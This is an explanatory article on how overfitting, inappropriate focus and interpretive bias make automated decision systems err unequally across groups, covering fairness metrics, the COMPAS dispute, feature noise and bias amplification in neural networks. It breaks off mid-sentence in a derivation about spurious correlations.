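# How overfitting, inappropriate focus and interpretive bias skew automated decisions

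## What do overfitting, inappropriate focus and interpretive bias mean?

An automated decision system is software whose output makes, or strongly shapes, a decision about a person, such as who gets a loan, who reaches a job interview or who waits for trial in jail. Most such systems contain a predictive model, a formula that a computer has fitted to records of past cases. These systems can produce worse results for one demographic group than for another even when nobody intended it or put deliberate prejudice into the records. Three failures can cause this. In overfitting, a model fits details of its training sample that do not hold for new cases. Inappropriate focus means that the system relies on information that should not drive the decision, or predicts something the decision is not about. Interpretive bias is a mismatch between what an output means and what its user takes it to mean.

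Overfitting, inappropriate focus and interpretive bias don't inherently involve race or sex. An overfitted model can predict rainfall badly, for example. But the errors can also affect one group more than another, even if nobody intends it. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that critics of the term "algorithmic bias" say it makes harms look like accidental side effects and so removes responsibility for them. However, someone may still be responsible for failing to notice a disparity that nobody intended.

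### One loan application

Suppose a bank wants software to help it decide on personal loans. It first has to define "a good borrower" as something a computer can count, and it chooses whether a customer defaulted within two years. That outcome is the target. The bank then gathers records of past customers, with each customer's income, debts, years in the current job and postcode as inputs. It splits the records into training data and test data. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the known outcomes in the training data as closely as possible. The bank holds back the test data to check how well the model predicts outcomes for people it was not fitted to. For a new applicant, the model produces a score, such as a 30 percent chance of default. The bank compares the score with a threshold, and a loan officer or another piece of software acts on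 the result.

Inappropriate focus can enter before training begins. If the bank chooses "profit per customer" as its target when the decision is meant to be about ability to repay, even a very accurate model will rank people by the wrong thing. The best-known real case is a US health programme that used patients' costs as a proxy for their medical need. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, give the example of a university that wants to predict "student success". First-year and second-year grades both seem reasonable targets, but if minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, first-year grades will count against them in decisions on admission or aid.

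The inputs can also be a problem. A postcode may act as a proxy, or stand-in, for race. Race is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on it. Deleting race from the records does little good while postcodes and similar variables still carry the same information.

Overfitting happens during training. Suppose a lender's records include eleven customers from one small town, nine of whom defaulted after a factory closed. A flexible enough model will penalize that town heavily. This lowers its error on the training data, but the next applicant from the town is refused for a reason that stopped applying years ago. An overfitted model usually does well on the training data and noticeably worse on the test data.

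Interpretive bias occurs when a user misunderstands a model's output. For example, a loan officer may read a score of "7 out of 10" as a 70 percent chance of default, when it means that the applicant looks riskier than about six in ten past customers. A manager may also mistake a predictor for a cause. Fazelpour and Danks point out that enrolling in advanced classes may well predict success at university, but that moving every struggling student into advanced classes would still be a mistake.

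In practice the failures overlap. A penalty on a small town looks like both overfitting and reliance on an input that should not count. One way to tell the failures apart is to imagine having ten times as many records. The chance effect of the factory would average out, but the link between postcode and race would remain and probably become clearer. More records would not stop the officer from misreading the scale.

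### Deviation from which standard?

Birhane's entry defines algorithmic bias as prejudicial, unjust, inaccurate or otherwise unequal performance. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) prefer an older, more neutral sense, in which bias "simply refers to deviation from a standard", which may be statistical, legal or moral. In their example, women make up 7.8 percent of the aerospace engineering profession and 97 percent of the speech and language pathology profession. Both figures deviate from the makeup of the population, but whether either is a moral bias depends on a moral standard and on how the professions got that way. The neutral sense is more useful here because it requires anyone who alleges bias to say what the system deviates from. It also allows for beneficial deviations, as when developers train a health system on deliberately altered data so that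 it will not perpetuate an unjust status quo.

Danks and London list five sources of bias. Training data bias arises when the data do not match the intended use, as when a self-driving car meant for the whole United States is trained only in Pittsburgh and learns that city's driving habits. Algorithmic focus bias concerns information that an algorithm ought not to use, whether for statistical, moral or legal reasons. These standards can conflict, since using a legally forbidden variable violates the legal standard, but leaving it out may make the predictions deviate from the statistical one. Processing bias comes from the algorithm itself, for instance from a statistical method whose estimates are off target on average. Transfer context bias comes from use outside the intended setting, such as driving the American car on British roads or using a research hospital's software in a rural clinic.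 Interpretation bias, their name for interpretive bias, is a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user needs.

Overfitting has no heading of its own in this list. It appears under processing, and in a slightly surprising role, since what Danks and London count as a bias there is the usual cure. That cure is regularisation, which penalises a model for being complicated. In a common version, training looks for the set of weights *w* (the adjustable numbers in the model) that makes the following as small as possible:

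$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum measures how far the predictions for the *n* training cases fall from the known outcomes. The added term grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how much that term counts. When λ is zero, the model may fit every chance pattern in the records. A larger λ pulls the weights towards zero, so the small town gets a mild penalty or almost none. The estimates are then deliberately off target on average so that they vary less from one sample to the next. Danks and London think this may be the right choice for future performance, but they still call it a source of bias because the developer has introduced one deviation to reduce another.

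Inappropriate focus is a broader term than their "focus bias", which covers the use of information in the inputs or training data. It also includes a badly chosen target, which Fazelpour and Danks place at a separate stage they call problem specification. The two are worth grouping because a system that predicts cost when the question is need and one that predicts need from irrelevant signs both focus on the wrong thing, and collecting more records of the same kind will not fix either.

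### Measuring a difference between groups

Suppose the bank tests its model by lending to everyone for a while, 200 people from Group A and 200 from Group B, and then checks who defaulted. For simplicity, the model rates each person as either high or low risk, and the bank plans to refuse everyone rated high risk. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, defaulted | 35 | 70 |
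| High risk, repaid | 15 | 30 |
| Low risk, defaulted | 15 | 10 |
| Low risk, repaid | 135 | 90 |
| Base rate (share who defaulted) | 25% | 40% |
| Selection rate (share approved) | 75% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 25% |
| False-negative rate | 30% | 12.5% |
| Default rate among high-risk ratings | 70% | 70% |
| Default rate among low-risk ratings | 10% | 10% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the good outcome, here a loan. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. For Group B, it is 50/75, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools use both measures, and have been in force since 5 July 2023 according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer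 and Worker Protection (DCWP). *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) quotes the definition of selection rate, which counts people whom a tool moves forward in the hiring process or assigns to a classification. The text of the rule, as American Legal Publishing reproduces it, defines the impact ratio the same way as above, with a parallel version for tools that produce scores.

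Neither measure accounts for who would have repaid, but error rates do. The false-positive rate is the share of people who repaid whom the model had rated high risk, which was 15 of 150 in Group A and 30 of 120 in Group B. The false-negative rate is the share of defaulters whom the model had rated low risk. Here "positive" means a prediction of default, which counts against the applicant. Hiring software usually predicts success instead, so a good candidate who is wrongly rejected is a false negative.

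The definition of the false-positive rate above matches the formal one in Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses the wrong denominator, describing the rate as a share of everyone predicted to have the trait. On the bank's figures, that gives 30 percent for both groups, so the gap between them disappears.

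Calibration, in her definition, means that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. The bank's model is calibrated in this sense because 70 percent of people with a high rating and 10 percent of those with a low rating default in both groups. Some authors also require scores to match actual rates, so that 70 percent of people who score 0.7 have the outcome. A related criterion, predictive parity, requires only that the same share of people above the threshold have the outcome in each group. With a two-valued score, calibration guarantees predictive parity. With finer scores it may not, because one group's members can score just above the threshold while the other's score far above it.

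The bank's model is clearly biased against Group B when measured by false-positive rates, though not when measured by calibration. A reliable borrower from Group B is two and a half times as likely to be refused as one from Group A.

### The COMPAS dispute

A real argument like this broke out in 2016 over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. It does not use race as an input. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records. It treated scores of 5 or more as high and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Of 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again, 805 had high scores, a false-positive rate of 45 percent. Of 1,488 such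 white defendants, 349 had high scores, a rate of 23 percent. The false-negative rate was 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that the tool satisfies predictive parity. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this claim, since 63 percent of high-scoring Black defendants and 59 percent of high-scoring white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica replied that the situation looks very different to the defendants, particularly those whom the tool wrongly classified as future criminals.

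Neither side had its arithmetic wrong on this point. Chouldechova showed that the two findings come as a package. Take a group with base rate *p*, and write PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who do have the outcome, FPR for the false-positive rate and FNR for the false-negative rate. The correctly flagged make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group, and the wrongly flagged (1 − *p*)FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrongly to correctly flagged people must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives

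$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If a risk tool has the same positive predictive value in two groups whose reoffending rates differ, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same across the groups, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward data, the reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

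In the bank's table, bringing Group B's false-positive rate down to 10 percent means the bank can flag only 12 of the 120 people who would repay. If 70 percent of those it flags must still be defaulters, it can flag only 28 of the 80 defaulters, and the false-negative rate rises from 12.5 to 65 percent. The ratings would also lose their calibration, because a low rating would now mean a 32.5 percent chance of default in Group B and 10 percent in Group A. For COMPAS, Chouldechova estimates that the same change would raise the false-negative rate for Black defendants to around 70 percent.

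Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores with any number of values. They require scores to be calibrated within each group and to have the same average in both groups among people who turn out to have the outcome, and also among people who turn out not to. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can all nearly hold only if one of those two cases nearly holds. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, whether by a panel of human judges or a computer.

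It doesn't settle which standard should give way. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, holds that calibration is the only one of these statistical measures that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups. Lily Hu objects that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will be miscalibrated for others unless it is perfectly accurate. Data on COMPAS partly support her objection: ProPublica found that 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended, compared with 61.2 percent of men with the same rating.

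The case for equalizing error rates is that unequal rates can lead to unequal penalties. Chouldechova imagines a policy that gives everyone with a high score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between groups by the gap in false-positive rates times the gap between the two penalties. With ProPublica's figures and penalties a year apart, Black defendants who do not reoffend would get about two and a half months more on average. She suggests that in some cases it may be better to give up equal PPV, perhaps by using a different threshold for each group. But this would conflict with another standard, because the system would then use race explicitly, which, as Fazelpour and Danks note, often draws strict scrutiny from US courts.

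Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, regards statistical fairness measures as at best diagnostics, which may point to a discriminatory system but should never serve as constraints to satisfy. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no disparity. Equal error rates would not answer the objections to jailing people for what they might do. That seems right, and it is a reason to claim less on the basis of these measures. "COMPAS is biased" needs to be made more specific before anyone can check it, for example as "COMPAS has unequal false-positive rates by race, measured against new arrests".

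### What "unbiased data" could mean

New arrests are an imperfect measure of new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some of the people recorded as law-abiding probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the base rates and error rates are both off, and nobody can tell from the records by how much.

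Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) build on this point in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. Critics of fairness adjustments say that they make predictions less accurate and so put the public at risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that accuracy measured against rearrest is accuracy at predicting a racially skewed outcome, so losing some of it need not be harmful. The argument is sound, but it does not show that true rates of offending are equal across racial groups. They acknowledge that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, and this limits both sides. They also report that models like COMPAS worsen the bias already in the data. However, they call the Broward records COMPAS's training data, when ProPublica collected those records from people whom the finished tool had already scored. The finding therefore applies more to models fitted to such records than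 to COMPAS itself.

The Broward data also had a simpler fault. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how the journalists assembled the data, which raised the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1 percent, compared with 36.2 percent in a corrected sample. The error distorts base rates and predictive values but has little effect on false-positive and false-negative rates, so it does not overturn ProPublica's headline finding. The exact figures of 51 and 39 percent, or 63 and 59, are less reliable.

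Data free of deliberate prejudice can still be flawed in several ways. Fazelpour and Danks distinguish bias in the world the data describe from bias in how it is measured. Accurate records of an unfair university will show some students failing more often because of that unfairness. Even at a fair university, records can mislead if the measure of success includes teachers' slanted opinions, a problem known as label bias. Some outcomes are never recorded. A bank does not normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its repayment data cover only those approved by earlier decisions, which Fazelpour and Danks call the selective labels problem. The bank in the table avoided this problem by lending to all 400 applicants, including the 150 it had rated high risk, but few real banks would do so.

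## Can a model treat groups unequally when the data are accurate?

Even if the bank had records for millions of customers, with every outcome correct and nobody missing, its model could still make bigger errors for one group than for the other. One reason is that inputs such as test scores and questionnaires measure people imprecisely, and the same imprecision can affect two groups differently. Another is that a model fitted to both groups together may do worse on the group that is harder to predict than a model fitted to that group alone.

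### Equal noise, unequal errors

A student's exam mark depends partly on what she knows and partly on luck, such as how well she slept or which questions came up. When the mark is an input to a model, statisticians call the luck feature noise. This noise averages out to zero in every group, so it doesn't bias any group's marks overall. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2020) found that a model's errors can still differ between groups when the noise is equally large for everyone, even with unlimited data, correct outcomes and the same true relation between inputs and outcome in both groups.

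In an invented example, group A makes up 90 percent of a population and has a mean true risk of 50 on some scale, while group B makes up the other 10 percent and has a mean of 30. Within each group the true risks have a variance of 100, so a typical member is about 10 points from the group's mean. A questionnaire gives each person a score equal to their true risk plus random noise, which also has a variance of 100. A developer who knows the true risks of past cases fits the straight line that predicts true risk from score with the smallest squared error.

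The overall mean is 48. True risk has a total variance of 136, made up of 100 within the groups and 36 from the distance between their means (0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 18²). The noise adds another 100, so the scores have a variance of 236. The slope of the best line is the share of that variance that reflects real differences in risk:

$$b=\frac{136}{236}\approx 0.58$$

Because the scores are noisy, a very high score is probably high partly by luck, so the best line moves every prediction towards the overall mean of 48. For a score *x* it predicts 48 + 0.58(*x* − 48). Without noise, the slope would be 1 instead of 0.58.

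Because the noise averages out, a group's mean score equals its mean true risk. Write μ for the overall mean and μ<sub>g</sub> for the group's mean. On average, the line understates the group's risk by

$$\mu_g-\big[\mu+b(\mu_g-\mu)\big]=(1-b)(\mu_g-\mu)$$

For Group A this is 0.42 × 2, or about 0.8 points. For Group B it is 0.42 × (−18), so the line overstates the group's average risk by about 7.6 points. Group A's error is smaller because the group makes up 90 percent of the people and so largely determines the mean that the predictions move towards. The number of records does not appear in the formula, so collecting more would not change these errors.

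Whether this hurts Group B depends on what the score is for. If the scale measured job skill, the same line would overstate Group B's skill on average. The line also treats the groups equally in one sense, since people whose true risk is 30 get an average prediction of about 38 in either group, and Group B has more such people. But the predictions are not calibrated by group. If the risks and the noise are normally distributed, then among people with the same prediction, those from Group B have a true risk 10 points lower on average.

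The developer can fix this by adding group membership as an input. Each prediction then moves towards the mean of the person's own group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true risk | 50 | 30 |
| Mean prediction, single line | 49.2 | 37.6 |
| Mean prediction, with group membership | 50 | 30 |
| Mean squared error, single line | 52 | 109 |
| Mean squared error, with group membership | 50 | 50 |

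When the model uses group membership, both groups get more accurate predictions. However, two people with the same true risk but from different groups get predictions 10 points apart on average, and the system openly uses what may be a protected attribute. Khani and Liang prove that this trade-off holds generally in linear regression. Including group membership removes the gap in average error, but the noisier the other inputs are, the more weight the model puts on membership.

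A model that uses group membership also adapts more slowly to distribution shift, a difference between the population it was trained on and the one it is used on. Suppose Group B's mean risk rises to 50. The single line now has the same average error in both groups, but the model with group membership still predicts 10 points less for a member of Group B than for a member of Group A with the same score. In the case Khani and Liang work out, the developer repeatedly adds an equal-sized batch of new data and refits the model, and after nine batches the gap is still about a tenth of what it was.

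Better measurement avoids the trade-off. Khani and Liang suggest measuring the same thing repeatedly so the developer can estimate the noise and correct for it. In the example, averaging two questionnaires per person would halve the noise variance and cut Group B's overstatement from 7.6 to 4.8 points. Leaving out a relevant input has the opposite effect, because it is equivalent to adding infinite noise to that input. With no usable score, the model would predict 48 for everyone, and the gap in average error would be the full 20 points.

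Khani and Liang tested the idea on crime rates in 1,994 US communities, the final grades of 649 secondary-school students and the final grade averages of 20,798 law students. They added equal noise to every input except group membership, or removed inputs one at a time, and averaged the results over 100 random splits into training and test data. When the model could not use group membership, noise widened the gap in average error between racial groups for the communities and the law students, and between the sexes for the school students. Noise did not widen the gap between male and female law students, whose average grades differed by only 0.005 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 between the racial groups.

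The gap in squared error behaved differently, because it depends on the groups' variances and sizes as well as their means. Noise widened it for the communities and for the law students grouped by race, but not for either dataset grouped by sex. White students made up 86 percent of the law data, and once the model could use race, noise no longer widened the racial gap in squared error. These tests confirm the mechanism, but they don't measure how much of an existing disparity comes from noise, because Khani and Liang added the noise themselves.

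Real inputs are often more informative about one group than another, unlike the questionnaire in the invented example. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs. Bias is the model's systematic departure from that predictor. Variance is the error that comes from the accidents of one training sample, as when a flexible model memorises a few examples from a small group. If noise differs between groups, the developer can equalise their expected errors only by finding more information or accepting worse predictions than the inputs allow.

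For instance, suppose the questionnaire's noise variance were 300 in Group B and still 100 in Group A. Even if the model used group membership, the lowest possible mean squared error would be 75 in Group B and 50 in Group A. The developer could write a better questionnaire for Group B. Deliberately making Group A's predictions worse could also equalise the errors, but it would not obviously help anyone.

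### Easy groups and hard groups

The choice of model can also widen a gap between groups. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, studied neural networks, the layered models that developers commonly use for images. These networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. If one group's patterns are simpler than another's, a network that trains on both groups may learn the simpler patterns at the expense of the more complicated ones.

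To measure this, Bell and Sagun train a separate network on each group, with equal numbers of examples, and record the difference in test accuracy. They then train one network on both groups and record the difference again. The amplification factor is the second difference divided by the first. For example, if the separate networks scored 90 and 80 percent and the joint network scored 90 and 78 percent, the factor would be 12/10, or 1.2.

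Bell and Sagun's first experiments used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, with pairs of categories standing in for social groups. The easy pair was flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard pair was medium-sized mammals and carnivores. They merged the two tasks into one, so that each of the two answers covered one category from the easy pair and one from the hard pair. The network reached perfect accuracy on the training pictures in both groups. On new pictures, it was noticeably less accurate for the hard pair than for the easy pair, and the gap was larger than would be expected from training on each pair separately.

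Across 30 tasks of this kind, the factor was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much simpler one. The lower factor does not make LeNet the fairer choice, because the simpler models had poor accuracy overall and may have narrowed the gap by performing badly for every group.

These tasks are rather artificial because no ordinary category contains both flowers and a kind of land mammal. The joint network has to learn two unrelated rules for the same answer. Bell and Sagun's tests on more realistic data are more persuasive. One used FairFace, a set of face photographs with annotators' judgements of age and race. Bell and Sagun gave every racial category the same number of photographs and the same mix of ages, so neither scarcity nor a link between race and age could produce a gap. They then trained a ResNet-18 to sort the faces into nine age bands.

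Joint training can widen some disparities and narrow others, even within one dataset. Bell and Sagun's jointly trained network did worse on faces labelled Black than on those in most other categories, and in all but one comparison the gap was wider than with separate networks. When they compared each category with faces labelled white instead, joint training narrowed every gap. The racial labels are also open to question because annotators assigned them from appearance, and Bell and Sagun criticise the dataset's makers for treating race as objective.

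Bell and Sagun's other test used Dollar Street, photographs from households around the world, with 138 kinds of object to recognise. Joint training widened the gaps between the poorest quarter of households and each of the other quarters, but slightly narrowed those between the richest quarter and the two middle ones. This evidence is weaker than the FairFace result because they had too few photographs to give each income group the same mix of objects.

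Counting examples would not have revealed these gaps, and it is hard to predict from the data which group will be harder to classify. On CIFAR-100, the distance between two categories' average images explained only about 6 percent of the variation in how well a network distinguished them, and different models ranked the pairs differently. An auditor therefore has to test the trained model as well as inspect the data.

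Balancing the data may not be enough to close accuracy gaps between groups. Bell and Sagun shrank the gaps substantially by adding photographs labelled Black until that category had about 1.6 times as many as each of the others. Showing the network the existing photographs in that category twice as often also helped, though less. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) reports that giving more weight to harder categories of images similarly reduced gaps that remained in balanced data.

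Even when two groups are the same size, an error in a model can harm one more than the other. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses a linear model that two groups share. How much an error in the model's weights harms each group depends on how that group's inputs are distributed. The same error can therefore harm groups of different sizes equally if their inputs have the same spread.

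### A theory of amplification

Experiments cover only the models and datasets that someone has tried. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, a group that also includes Sagun, worked out when joint training should widen a gap. Their measure follows the same idea as the amplification factor, but with squared error in place of accuracy:

$$\text{ADD}=\frac{\big|R_2(\hat f)-R_1(\hat f)\big|}{\big|R_2(\hat f_2)-R_1(\hat f_1)\big|}$$

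Here *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the expected errors on new cases from the two groups, *f̂* is the joint model, and *f̂*<sub>1</sub> and *f̂*<sub>2</sub> are the separate ones. ADD stands for "amplification of difficulty disparity". Joint training amplifies the disparity when ADD is above 1 and reduces it when ADD is below 1.

ADD can be misleading because it does not measure the size of the disparity. In one special case, Subramonian and colleagues find that ADD is approximately *c*/|*c* − 1|, where *c* is the variance of the random error in Group 2's outcomes divided by that in Group 1's. ADD is therefore about 11 when *c* is 1.1 and about 2 when *c* is 2. But the joint model's gap is proportional to *c*, so it is almost twice as large when *c* is 2. ADD still falls because the gap between the separate models grows even faster.

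The theory covers ridge regression, which is linear regression with the penalty λ‖*w*‖² from the loan example. Subramonian and colleagues vary the model's size by changing how many random combinations of the inputs it uses, each with its own adjustable weight. This is a simplified stand-in for a neural network. The groups may differ in how much their inputs vary, in how noisy their outcomes are and in the true rule that links inputs to outcomes. The formulas give the expected errors when the numbers of records, inputs and weights are all very large.

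They predict amplification even when the groups are equally large and no input is misleading. The effect of model size depends on the number of inputs per record. With more inputs than records, ADD peaks when the model has as many weights as records, and it stays above 1 in larger models. With fewer inputs than records, the joint model's gap shrinks as the model grows and then levels off, usually above zero. Amplification in large models is worst when the numbers of inputs and records are nearly equal.

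Regularisation also affects ADD. A very strong penalty pushes all the weights close to zero, so the joint and separate models make almost the same uninformative predictions and have almost the same gap. ADD is then close to 1, but this does not show that the model is fair. As the penalty weakens, ADD rises above 1 and levels off in overparameterised models, which have enough adjustable numbers to fit every training example perfectly. In smaller models, it generally falls below 1. In models near the boundary between the two, it first falls and then rises, so a moderate penalty may work best.

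To study early stopping, Subramonian and colleagues treat training for a time *t* as equivalent to a penalty of 1/*t*, because training gradually lets the weights move away from zero, much as weakening the penalty does. Under this equivalence, stopping very early keeps ADD near 1, and training longer increases amplification in overparameterised models. The researchers suggest that a large model may eventually pick up shortcuts, patterns that predict well for one group but not for another.

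The formulas closely matched simulations with only 400 records. For a more realistic test, the team used Colored MNIST, handwritten digits coloured red or green at random. The task was to distinguish digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, with colour as the group. The team deliberately mislabelled 5 percent of the red training digits and 25 percent of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different error rates, but a network trained on both did about equally well on each. The theory correctly predicted this smaller gap, which occurs because the network also learns to read green digits from the more accurately labelled red ones.

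*Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) describes a related benefit called positive transfer. When two groups follow similar enough rules, a single model trained on both can perform better for each group than separate models. This is a good argument against giving each group its own model whenever a gap appears, particularly if one group has few records.

Classifying Colored MNIST images is very different from making decisions about people. The theory also uses a linear model, which often cannot learn what a single unit of an ordinary neural network computes, even with random combinations of inputs. It assumes that the data are approximately normally distributed, that no inputs are missing, and that the developer knows each person's group. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear networks may amplify disparities in other ways.

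### Do larger models or shorter training help?

Bell and Sagun's experiments with ResNet-18 agree with parts of this theory and conflict with others. Widening the network lowered the amplification factor almost to 1, which is compatible with the prediction that a larger model sometimes has a smaller gap. But the factor peaked at around 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1, whereas the theory predicts a factor near 1 when training is short. Changing the strength of the penalty on the weights had almost no effect. Penalizing how sharply the network's output responds to small changes in its input lowered the factor below 1.

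Simplicity bias may explain the early peak. A neural network can learn the easy group's simple patterns well before the hard group's complicated ones, and a linear model is less able to do this. But even in linear models, the order in which groups benefit can change. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) analysed a linear classifier as it trained on two groups. In one example, the smaller group had more varied inputs and its error fell faster at first, but the larger group later overtook it. Which group the classifier favoured therefore depended on when training stopped.

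Stopping training early can be a serious mistake when one group is very small. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on images of which about 3 percent belonged to the minority. They fitted the network to the majority alone, then continued with all the data. The network needed on average 469 more passes through the data to settle on a solution that took account of the minority, although its weights had to change by only about 0.6 percent. They put a standard training run at a few hundred passes, so a developer could easily stop too soon without seeing a problem in the overall accuracy.

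Evidence from a wider range of data suggests that using a larger model is not a dependable way to close a gap between groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares four ResNets, from 18 to 101 layers, on seven datasets. The larger networks tend to be slightly more accurate overall, but not consistently for the group with the worst results, and their fairness measures follow no clear pattern. The comparison does not include separate models for each group, so it cannot directly test the predictions about amplification.

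Subramonian and colleagues advise developers to try several penalties or training times and look for a good balance between overall error and amplification on held-out data. To do this, developers need separate models for comparison and must know each person's group. They should also check each group's error separately, because the ratio can fall while the gap grows, and a gap can close only because predictions got worse for the better-served group.

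## Why does overfitting harm small groups more?

When a training sample contains many people from one group and few from another, a model can learn a general rule that suits the large group and memorise the members of the small one. It then makes no errors on either group's training records but makes many more errors on new members of the small group than on new members of the large one.

Suppose a network has to sort photographs of faces into blond and not blond, and almost all the blond people in the training data are women. The look of the hair is a core feature, meaning an input whose link to the outcome holds wherever the system is used. Signs of gender are a spurious feature, because they predict the outcome in the training data but not reliably elsewhere or for every group. A network that treats every man as not blond gets nearly all the men right, and its remaining errors are mostly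 the few blond men. A small network can only fix those errors by changing its general rule. An overparameterised network can instead use accidental details of each photograph, such as a shadow or a patch of background, to label that photograph correctly. Once its training error is zero, nothing in training makes it rely more on hair. A photograph of a new blond man lacks those accidental details, so the network applies its general rule and labels him not blond.

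### The 2020 experiments

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. They divided the photographs into four groups by label (blond or not) and spurious attribute (male or female), and measured each model by its worst-group error, the highest of its error rates on the four groups. Blond men were the smallest group, at just under 1 percent of the training photographs.

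Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a group this small hardly counts. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used a common remedy called reweighting, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\text{loss}\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *p̂* is the share of the training data in the example's group. Dividing by *p̂* gives all four groups the same total weight, so each photograph of a blond man counts more than 100 times as much as in ordinary training.

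They trained networks of different widths on CelebA. They also used Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with the background usually matching the bird. They varied the size of the Waterbirds model by changing the number of random combinations of image features it used.

| Model, trained with reweighting | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
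|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random combinations | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models large enough to fit everything | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model. The training results would also have supported that choice, since the large models made no errors on the training data for any group.

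Larger models had higher worst-group error only when they were trained with reweighting. With ordinary training, worst-group error was above 50 percent on CelebA and about 44 percent on Waterbirds, regardless of model size. The reliance on gender or background in these experiments therefore did not come from model size. Reweighting reduced worst-group error in smaller models, but the largest models lost that benefit.

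### When is memorising the easier option?

Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training points to find out which properties of the data mattered. Each point had 100 noisy numbers that carried information about the label (the core feature) and 100 that carried information about a spurious attribute. The attribute matched the label for 90 percent of the points, which made up the majority. The core numbers had 100 times the noise variance of the spurious ones. The best small model had a worst-group test error of 28.5 percent, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55 percent. When the researchers replaced the spurious numbers with pure noise, a large model did best.

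Their explanation is that overparameterised models tend to find solutions that memorise as few points as possible. In the simulation, a rule that uses only the spurious numbers gets the 300 minority points wrong and almost nothing else. A rule that averages the core numbers gets 16 percent of all points wrong, because those numbers are so noisy. To reach zero training error, a model has to memorise the points its rule gets wrong. As a rough check on the explanation, the table gives the expected number of such points, calculated from the simulation's settings.

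| Training data (3,000 points) | Spurious rule | Core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% majority, clear spurious feature | 300 | 476 |
| 50% majority, clear spurious feature | 1,500 | 476 |
| 90% majority, spurious feature as noisy as the core one | 681 | 476 |

The spurious rule needs less memorising only in the first row, where the majority is large and the spurious feature is more informative than the core one. Both conditions also mattered in the simulations. Large models had a lower worst-group error than every small model when the groups were balanced. When the majority was 90 percent, they did worse than small models only if the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core one. The counts are a rough guide, because a real model can combine both features.

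Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of this for a linear model. They gave it a large number of extra inputs that were pure noise, so that it could memorise a person by putting weight on that person's particular noise without changing its predictions for anyone else. Each memorised point makes the weights larger. Write *n*<sub>min</sub> for the number of minority points, *n* for all points and σ² for the size of the noise. The weights of some model that ignores the core feature, and of every model that ignores the spurious one, then satisfy

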